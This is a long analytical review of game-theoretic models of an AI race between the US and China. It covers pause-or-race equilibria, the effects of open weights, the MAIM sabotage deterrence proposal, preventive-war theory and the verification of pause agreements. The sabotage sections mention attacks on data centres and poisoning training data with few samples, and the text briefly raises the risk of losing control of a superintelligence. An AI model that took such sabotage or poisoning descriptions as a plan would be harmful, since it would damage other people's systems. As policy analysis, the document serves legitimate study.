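In Armstrong's model, teams never consider a disaster worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. The value of a safe win is set at 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be many times larger.

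A simplified calculation for two equal states shows why C matters so much. Suppose that losing is worth 0 and that a state which races alone is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause has an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Breaking the pause is the better choice if C is less than about 2.3. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner shared some of the benefits, breaking the pause would be better only if C were less than about 1.3.

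Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes, which they call worlds:

- In Preemption, both states race. This is the usual outcome near parity unless the states think a catastrophe would be very costly.
- In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Each state would prefer the pause, but neither wants to be the only one pausing.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway. The follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.
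- In Safe Harmony, both states fear a catastrophe so much that they pause.

Subversion is the outcome that worries people who oppose a unilateral American pause. It arises when the leader has a substantial lead, so a longer lead can make the leader cautious but not the follower. Preemption is closer to President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which implies that the loser gets almost nothing.

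The deciding factor in this game is how bad the two governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, and cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. American public opinion is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. But the argument doesn't require altruism, because at high enough values of C, pausing is in each government's own interest even when the two are equally matched.

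### A race that can stop at a tie

Most of these games let each side choose its safety level once, but real laboratories can watch each other and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible only once the more capable company goes beyond what safety research can handle, and its likelihood depends on how far beyond that the company has gone.

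In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, the trailing company always develops at full speed. The leader may also race for a while, but if safety research is not too far behind, it eventually slows or stops and lets its rival catch up. Once the companies are level and safety research has caught up, both advance only as fast as safety research does. The trailing company's speed does no harm in this game because only the most capable AI creates danger.

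Whether the companies pace or race depends on how dangerous racing is and how profitable it is to be ahead. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. If the effective hazard, a measure of the danger, is below (1 − g)(α − β), joint pacing cannot last. If it is above (1 − g)α, the companies can pace, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, either pacing or racing is possible.

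For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and safety research advances at half the maximum speed, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If it advances at nine tenths of the maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the companies give up less growth by waiting for it.

In the middle range, a company's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, the rival intends to race forever. The leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the leader racing. Both companies would earn more if each could count on the other to slow down.

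In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a leader that wants joint restraint has to give up its lead to get it, and the restraint begins at parity. A narrow gap therefore has a different effect than in Armstrong's game. Fudenberg and Koh's game leaves out the possibility that American officials fear, in which the follower overtakes the leader and keeps going with an AI that gives it military control. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

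Information also helps here, whereas it mostly hurts in Armstrong's game. A company that can see its rival cheating can respond by racing, and the threat of that response discourages cheating. If new models stay hidden before release, a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing works only if this delay is short enough. Chinese laboratories appear to publish their strongest models fairly soon, while some of the most capable American models stay inside the companies for months. In this respect, the closed laboratories may be the bigger obstacle to restraint.

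This treatment of information is more realistic because Washington and Beijing have many chances to react to each other. Armstrong's applies better to a final sprint in which one side could win before the other has time to respond.

### Openness as a cause of racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that the race would be closer if developers were open, which he defined as promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If everyone has these, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work close to the frontier.

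Bostrom worried mainly that the leader would lose the ability to pause. Some safety measures may depend on the details of a finished system. A team that takes six more months to build and test them may lose its lead to a careless rival that is only a few weeks behind. The same problem arises if safety makes an AI less useful, because only a team with a long lead can run a safe system at a hundredth of the speed for a while and stay ahead. The more teams there are near the frontier, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

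He also gave reasons why openness might help. Outsiders can check a published system for faults its makers overlooked. Teams that expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. But that expectation requires a promise the developer can't easily break, and Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory which stays open only until its work becomes important has made no such promise. Alibaba's closed flagships and Beijing's draft export rules are good reasons to doubt that Chinese laboratories would publish a decisive model.

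Releasing only a model's weights also discloses less than Bostrom had in mind. A competitor that downloads Kimi K3 can build on it, but it doesn't learn everything it would need to train the next model.

### Gan's result that publication can end the race

The economist Li Gan reached almost the opposite conclusion in November 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. More research brings the goal closer but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe at one laboratory destroys all three. The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by 1.08, so a six-month lead multiplies them by about 1.6.

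Gan asks how much a month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's risk, before a laboratory accepts it. If a common rule bound all three laboratories, they would accept another month that lowered the hazard by 0.0025. When they race, each requires a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much.

Most of that difference comes from the prize, since a laboratory that delays alone improves its rivals' chances of winning it. The rest arises because each laboratory gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but takes account of only a third of the danger its haste creates, as the other two laboratories bear the remainder.

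If all three laboratories publish each discovery about capability as soon as they make it, they work from the same frontier. A laboratory that does more research brings everyone to the goal earlier, so it gains no head start and its chance of winning the prize stays at one in three.

The second cause of haste also disappears. If one laboratory does more research, it changes both the shared finishing date and the shared danger by a third as much as if all three did more. The ratio of benefit to danger is therefore the same for one laboratory acting alone as under a common rule, so the laboratory chooses the same pace.

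In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories reach the goal in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. The effect would be the same if everyone published immediately. The direction of this result is more credible than its size, because the numbers depend on unmeasured assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The numbers also imply that laboratories would cut research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06%, which is close to stopping.

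Gan acknowledges limits to this result. A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime, so part of the contest returns. The incentive to race also returns if laboratories keep some of their research private. The three laboratories are under one government, and the game leaves out foreign rivals who would read whatever they published. Gan treats restraint between countries in a separate paper. The result also does not explain why a company would start publishing. Openness slows the race by removing the reward for winning, and a company that hopes to win has no reason to give that up.

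### Who publishes, and what remains to be won

Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different situations. In Bostrom's, developers share a great deal but can still get ahead with one last discovery or more chips, while in Gan's they cannot get ahead at all. The incentive to race depends on whether a developer can still gain a lead, which in turn depends on which side publishes.

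If American and Chinese laboratories all published everything immediately, neither country could win by making a discovery, so the incentive to rush research would weaken, much as Gan finds. But the United States would still have about seven times as much computing power as China, and could run far more copies of the same AI. The two governments would probably keep competing over chips, electricity and military adoption. Complete publication would also give third parties every dangerous capability, and each country would have a strong reason to hold something back.

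In practice, the follower publishes most of its strong models and the leader keeps its best ones closed. The contest remains, because the leader's private work still keeps it ahead. Publication does not by itself bring the follower any closer, but it shows American companies how close their rivals are. It also helps Chinese laboratories catch up with one another, which puts more competitors near the frontier. Both effects raise the risk in Armstrong's game.

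In Armstrong's formula, the leader hurries because the follower would gamble to avoid losing, so the follower's enmity matters, not the leader's. Chinese publication may make Americans less afraid of a Chinese victory, but it doesn't reduce Beijing's fear of an American one. Reducing that fear would take a credible American promise to share. If that promise cut the follower's enmity from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader's safety level at a gap of 0.1 would double from 0.125 to 0.25.

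A deal to prevent a race may be hard to reach near parity. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical knowledge in return. They find that when the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

If neither side published, Chinese laboratories would learn less from one another and the gap would probably widen somewhat, though they could still copy methods and distil commercial American models. Each government would also know less about the other. That would lower the risk if a small lead is decisive, but it would also encourage exaggerated fears, like those about Soviet missiles, and make it harder for either side to trust that the other had slowed down.

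Chinese openness is probably a minor cause of racing. The pressure on American laboratories comes mainly from how good Chinese models are. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing their models but kept improving them at the same rate, an American company that paused for a year would still expect them to overtake it.

### What rivals did after R1 and K3

If a narrow gap encourages racing, we would expect American companies to have spent more, released models faster or taken fewer precautions after a strong Chinese release. There is some evidence on each, but it is hard to interpret.

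Spending rose after DeepSeek published R1, although investors at first expected it to fall because the model seemed to show that good AI needed fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% between 24 and 27 January 2025, but Taboga reports that the company's revenue then grew from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

Fear of China could have contributed to this, but customer demand is a simpler explanation. On OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories grew from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Companies needed more chips to meet that demand, regardless of what DeepSeek did. Revenue figures also combine chips that train new models with chips that serve customers, and only the training chips would be clear evidence of a race.

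Release dates look more suggestive of racing, though they can change without any change in the research. A few days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. Google also released new models. Training a leading model takes longer than a few days, so Opus 5 must have been nearly ready, and K3 could have affected only when it was released. Some commentators think American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments, though Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. If they do, a quick release would be better evidence of the size of their hidden lead than of how hard they were racing.

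American companies also responded by publishing open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma family. These were smaller than the companies' best models, so they did not bring the industry much closer to the complete openness in Gan's game.

Public commitments to safety increased after K3, contrary to what a simple theory of racing would predict. Two months after K3, Amodei called for a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh write that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed to pace development. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits.

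This doesn't refute the race games. A company that would like everyone to slow down, but would fall behind if it did so alone, has good reason to call for a common rule and to keep racing until it gets one. Companies behave this way in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's game. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that racing would still carry a 54% chance of catastrophe even if every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times as much as in his main scenario. This is partly because the laboratories would respond to the extra safety by racing faster.

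Some companies accepted delays while a rival was close, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Z.ai did with the weights of GLM-5.3. Both cases are evidence that close competition does not rule out all caution. But a laboratory can keep training its next model while it delays releasing the last one, so the delays may not have weakened either company's position in research.

This evidence does not show that near parity with China caused American companies to race. It covers only two releases, R1 and K3, and Taboga describes what happened after each without claiming to isolate its effect. He also does not examine safety testing. American companies have close rivals at home too. When K3 appeared, the two models above it on the Artificial Analysis index came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Either company would have had a reason to hurry even if the best Chinese model had been two years behind.

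AI companies would provide better evidence if they disclosed how long they tested each model and which tests they shortened or dropped. Researchers could then check whether companies test less when a Chinese rival is close, and whether an equally close American rival has the same effect.

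## Sabotage, surprise and preventive force

A government that expects to lose the AI race could try to wreck its rival's project by hacking it, bombing its data centres or, at the extreme, starting a war. Nobody has publicly confirmed that one state has attacked another's AI project to stop it getting ahead. Arguments about whether near parity makes such an attack more likely therefore rest mostly on theory from the study of older wars.

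### Why a state may attack before it falls behind

War destroys things, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both be better off dividing the stakes according to those odds. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why rational governments may fight anyway. They hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. They may also face a commitment problem, in which they can't trust each other to keep a deal that nobody can enforce. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to the months before one state builds superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

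Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that this problem can lead to war when the shift in power is large and rapid. Suppose a leader and a follower are disputing something worth 100 points, 10 for the coming year and 90 for all later years. A war would destroy 10% of the value and give the winner the rest. The leader has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 40% chance once the follower catches up next year.

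If the leader attacks now, it can expect 70% of 90 points, or 63. If it waits, it gets at most 10 points this year. The follower could then expect 48.6 points from fighting and would accept no less, which leaves the leader at most 41.4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 51.4 points, so the leader attacks.

Both sides would have preferred a permanent split of 68 to 32 over war, because the follower can expect only 27 points from fighting today. But the follower can't commit to keeping that split. A year later, its share of the remaining 90 points would be worth 28.8, but it could expect 48.6 from fighting.

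When the future counts for much more than the coming year, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in the odds and d is the fraction that war destroys. The example meets this condition because the left side is 0.27 and d is 0.1. If the shift were only 10 percentage points, the left side would be 0.09 and the leader would have no reason to attack.

The formula also implies that no shift, however large, justifies a war that destroys half of what is at stake. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy more than that. Powell's model does not cover limited attacks, but by the same reasoning, sabotage is more tempting than war, because the attacker might lose very little in a covert attack on a data centre.

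Fearon adds that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion. German leaders risked a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had little reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

### Either state can feel it is falling behind

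The follower is the declining state if it thinks the leader will soon have a monopoly on decisive AI. Suppose it has a 40% chance of winning a war today and would have a 5% chance against such a monopoly. If war again destroys 10% of the value, Powell's formula gives 0.315, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the follower attacks. If it expects to match the leader's AI within months, its chance might fall only to 35%. The formula then gives 0.045, which is below the threshold, so it does not attack.

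Delaney argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China has less reason to attack if it is confident of catching up quickly. But he also notes that China has far fewer chips, so it might remain uncompetitive even with the same models.

A rival that is catching up can give the leading state a reason to attack early. Washington might fear that a China with equally good AI would demand more over Taiwan or trade, and so prefer a confrontation sooner. But two states that have been about level for years do not have this reason to attack, because power is no longer shifting between them. The American lead in chips also means that a Chinese model that caught up would change the military balance by less than the test scores suggest. So far Washington has responded to Chinese progress with export controls.

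China might not wait, even if it were catching up. The standard theory predicts that a rising state will wait, since time is on its side, but *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War although they were weak or rising states.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may gamble on removing a threat because deterring it forever would cost more. A close and expensive AI race could create that temptation even at exact parity.

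Fearon suggests that the rising state could solve this problem by giving away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals take compensating gains. Publishing a model's weights is a similar transfer, and a state can't reverse it. But it reassures rivals only if they don't already have what the publisher gives them, so publishing the best American model's weights would reassure Beijing far more than publishing Kimi K3's reassured Washington.

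### The proposal to deter by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes turning the temptation to attack into a system of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The paper argues that any great power would act to stop a rival from building superintelligence. A state with sole access to it might invent new weapons faster than others could respond, and if that state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

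The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, recommend that states respond in steps, so that the target has a chance to stop. Delaney lists possible steps, from cyberattacks and covert damage to cables or power connections up to assassinating researchers and firing missiles at data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the chip supply chain, and suggests that such mutual threats may be the default outcome even if nobody plans them.

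Comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence can mislead, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also want governments to discuss what would provoke them, let rivals inspect their projects, and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that make them look as if they are preparing to seek dominance.

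### Objections and replies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the proposed red line is unclear and hard to monitor. Laboratories automate their research gradually, so a state could approach a full recursion in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. The last stage might also happen too fast for anyone to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

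That answer deals well with vagueness but less well with monitoring. A government would notice a power grid failure but might miss a breakthrough inside a foreign laboratory. Jason Ross Arnold raises this difficulty in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it affects any race to superintelligence. They are right, though it is a particular problem for a policy that depends on detecting the threat in time.

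MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay AI projects, because developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on how exposed the industry is, with huge data centres above ground, poor security at most laboratories and a fragile supply of chips.

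Even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. If a project costs 10 and is worth 100 when it succeeds, it is worth attempting unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90%.

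Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that it would learn from small early attacks how far its rivals were prepared to go. By their account, MAIM could slow a race without preventing it. To deter a determined state, its rivals would probably have to threaten more than its AI project, and MIRI warns that this would make escalation much more likely.

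In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. One of their concerns is that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because sabotage stops a project whether or not the victim can identify the attacker. But it still matters a great deal, because the victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

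Delaney later put rough numbers on the theory. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they help show that parity matters mainly by reducing the first probability.

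### What open weights put out of reach

Nobody can recall or destroy every copy of a published model, so the remaining targets for sabotage are models still in training, finished models with no outside copies, and the chips that train and run AI models.

Open models also limit the damage from an attack on closed ones. Suppose an American laboratory is nine months ahead of the best open model and loses all its weights and backups. If its chips and staff are unharmed, it can start again from the open model, so the attack sets it back roughly nine months. With a two-month lead, it would lose about two months. Near parity therefore reduces what a state gains by destroying a rival's weights. A state that wants to cause a longer delay has to destroy chips, which probably requires a more visible and violent attack.

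Large collections of chips are easy to find. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) gives an estimate of 751 megawatts for the site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. The most power-hungry racks need liquid cooling, so a company that lost such a site could not simply put replacement chips in an older building. But no single site is indispensable. The largest American data centre holds perhaps a tenth of the country's AI computing power, going by estimates from Epoch AI and Stanford.

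An attacker could also try to corrupt the training data. Help Net Security cites research showing that this takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however large the training set is, so it requires few resources. But it could also harm models on the attacker's own side, since Chinese and American developers draw on much of the same public data and can build on the same open models.

Countries without a leading laboratory may have the strongest motive to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Open weights should weaken that motive by giving Russia a nearly current model without theft, though they don't give it the chips to compete.

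### What a published model reveals

Fearon illustrates the danger of misjudged strength with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more than Russia about the quality of its own army, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it.

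Foreigners can test a published model instead of relying on claims about its abilities. But the test shows only the minimum that the country's AI can do, since the same laboratory or the army may have a better, unpublished model.

Secrecy can shorten the response window, the time a state has to detect and answer a rival's advance before that advance becomes decisive. If a recursion takes six months and the laboratory hides its progress for the first four, rivals have two months to respond. Spying might give them more time, but published weights would do so only if the laboratory released models during the recursion.

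Beijing probably has to guess more about its rival's AI than Washington does, because the American companies are ahead and keep their best models closed. Suppose an American monopoly would set China back 100 points and an act of sabotage would set it back 10, including the risk of retaliation. If the sabotage were certain to work, it would be worthwhile once Beijing put the chance of a hidden decisive breakthrough above 10%. If it worked half the time, the threshold would be 20%.

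When laboratories that routinely publish their models stop doing so, they can also cause false alarms. Alibaba's decision to keep its recent flagship models closed looks commercial. But if every Chinese laboratory stopped publishing during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials might suspect that China's army had taken over the models.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Governments attacked data centres in 2026, but during wars that had already begun. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the sites supported enemy intelligence work, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. Iran later threatened the planned Stargate AI campus in the Emirates.

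In October, Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that the first site, at Sasovo, housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex used to develop its AI model. President Zelensky called the campaign a "tit-for-tat response" to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres.

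This is the closest known case to an attack on an AI project, but it does not show that MAIM works, because Russia was nowhere near the frontier and Zelensky's stated motive was retaliation. *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* (volny.centrum.cz) adds that nobody had independently confirmed damage to the supercomputers, and that the drones at Sasovo may have been aimed at a neighbouring industrial plant.

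The attacks give some evidence of how much damage sabotage can do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Amazon could not recover data held only at two of its damaged sites, but most customers used backups to resume work elsewhere. That supports MIRI's point about saved copies. Russia would find it much harder to replace Yandex's American-designed chips, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's emphasis on hardware. The threat to Stargate may have had an effect without an attack, since the Emirates were reportedly reviewing the project by September.

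### Nuclear forces

Hendrycks and Khoja fear that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence, for example through much better missile defences or cyberweapons. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to do this. Governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attacker would have to disable nearly every weapon before the victim noticed. If the attacker disabled 95% of 500 warheads, the victim could still retaliate with the remaining 25.

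An AI that can find hidden missiles puts them at risk whether one side has it or both do, but parity affects how each government might react. If only one state is about to gain that ability, its rival has a reason to act first. If both have it, each may fear a surprise attack. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

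Suppose two equal states would each have a 60% chance of winning if they struck first, and war would destroy 10% of the value at stake. Each could expect 54% of that value from a surprise attack, and no peaceful division can give both of them that much. If striking first gave only a 55% chance, each would need 49.5%, and a peaceful division could just satisfy both. If war destroyed half the value, even states with a 60% chance would need only 30% each. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack keep the peace by making war very destructive. If AI seemed to let a state attack without retaliation, it would weaken that protection, even at perfect parity.

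Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed in that advantage but worried about it only late in the crisis. More often, the advantage leaves less room for compromise when something else has gone wrong. AI could make this worse by speeding up attacks and military planning, leaving leaders less time to check a warning or consider an offer. That danger depends on how far armies rely on fast systems, and would remain if both sides used the same open model.

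A state could also use nuclear weapons to stop an AI project. Delaney's list includes nuclear explosions high above the United States, which could damage the power grid and electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years. He considers this far less likely than a cyberattack. Parity clearly lowers this risk, because a government would hardly risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AI if it expected to have AI nearly as good within months.

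## Whether near-equal rivals can agree to slow down

If Washington and Beijing both paused work on more powerful AI, neither would need to race or sabotage the other. But each would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The danger of secret work depends on the response window, which is the time a state would have to react after its rival began to cheat. A state with a year to react can rely more on trust than a state with a month.

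Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates when such a pause between countries could hold, a case that Gan's work on competing laboratories left out. In the model, a leader and a follower consider pausing for 36 months while both continue safety research. The model begins when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research.

### How long a leader that stops stays ahead

Each month, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a. Diffusion, or what it picks up from the leader, closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. When the gap is G, the follower therefore gains a + δG in capability per month.

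If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less left to copy. The follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the monthly diffusion rate and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures of a six-month lag for the follower and a catch-up time of about twelve months. These imply that u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress. Suppose the gap is 100 points. The follower starts by gaining almost 17 points a month, about 13 from copying and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But after six months it still has 31 points to go and is gaining only 7 or 8 a month, so it needs another six months.

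This loosens Amodei's rule that a country can slow down only by the length of its lead. A leader six months ahead of a rival that mostly copies could stop for about a year. But nobody has measured the 80% figure. The same catch-up time would imply 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Gan also builds a fuller version in which computing power grows and better AI speeds up research. That version gives 81% for diffusion and produces the results below.

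### What cheating would pay

During a pause, each state can comply or secretly advance. Gan assigns these payoffs to a state, depending on what its rival does:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| State advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The numbers are calculated from assumed inputs. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each can expect 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A state that advances while the other pauses can expect 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative too.

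Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 1.0. With monitoring, a state that catches its rival cheating in time can restart its own programme, so the rival gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

If monitoring would produce an average of m findings a month, the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile when that chance reaches about 32%, because a 68% chance of a payoff of 3.2 and a 32% chance of a payoff of 1.0 average out at 2.5, the payoff from not cheating. This requires m to be at least 0.383/w, which is 0.032 findings a month for a twelve-month window.

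In Gan's model, an amount of monitoring m lowers each state's payoff by 27m. Each state gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, before monitoring is counted, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. That much monitoring is enough for deterrence only if the window is at least 6.89 months. At the start of the pause the window is twelve months, and the monitoring required lowers each state's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, which is still better than racing.

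Few generals would be satisfied with a 32% chance of detection. The rival complies because cheating gains it nothing on average, but if it cheated anyway, it would probably not be caught. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of catching a cheat within twelve months would have to give up about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

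The pause freezes the models, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a state that starts cheating later makes faster progress. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap has not changed.

At month 18.9 it falls to the critical 6.89 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If chips doubled every three months, the agreement would stop being workable at month 10.9. By the same logic, an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer, though Gan treats chip growth as given.

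The two states can make their agreement last longer by committing to equal, verified safety research. In Gan's example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5 because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable to both.

The exact dates deserve little weight because they change with the assumed risk of a race. Gan's comparisons between kinds of rival are more useful. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the chance is 80% in the simulation behind it. At 80%, a state that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable at first. The threat becomes believable once safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the agreement is worth so little that it fails almost immediately.

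### Rivals that are more alike

The follower in Gan's main example depends heavily on the leader. Its own research produces as much as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would. Gan then makes the follower stronger at research and reduces diffusion, while keeping it six months behind and moving at the same initial speed.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Last month the agreement can hold |
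|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0% | 6.0 months | Never |

A follower that copies the leader slows down as it approaches the leader's frozen models, but one that relies on its own research speeds up as it gets more chips. If the second kind of follower also had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Even this follower could still take part in an agreement if monitoring cost half as much as assumed, because the critical window would then be 3.45 months, which is shorter than its catch-up time.

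Exact equals face a further problem because the first secret advance puts the cheating side ahead. If even a slight lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Equals can therefore agree only if a decisive lead takes a long time to build. Gan measures that lead in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement cannot start. If a decisive lead takes nine months, the agreement can last until month 5.7, and if it takes twelve, until month 12.4.

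The disagreement between Anthropic and Ding over military adoption also matters here. If armed forces take years to turn better models into military power, as Ding argues, even equal rivals should have time to detect cheating on an agreement to pause. Parity is a poor basis for such an agreement if adoption takes only weeks.

### Parity by copying and parity by strength

Gan mentions publication only to note that it affects diffusion between countries, so applying the paper's results to open weights is an inference, though a useful one.

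A Chinese AI industry six months behind America's might get most of its progress from American models and methods, or it might have come as far without them. Its models would get the same test scores in both cases, but Washington could pause much more safely in the first, because the Chinese industry would run short of things to copy soon after American companies stopped.

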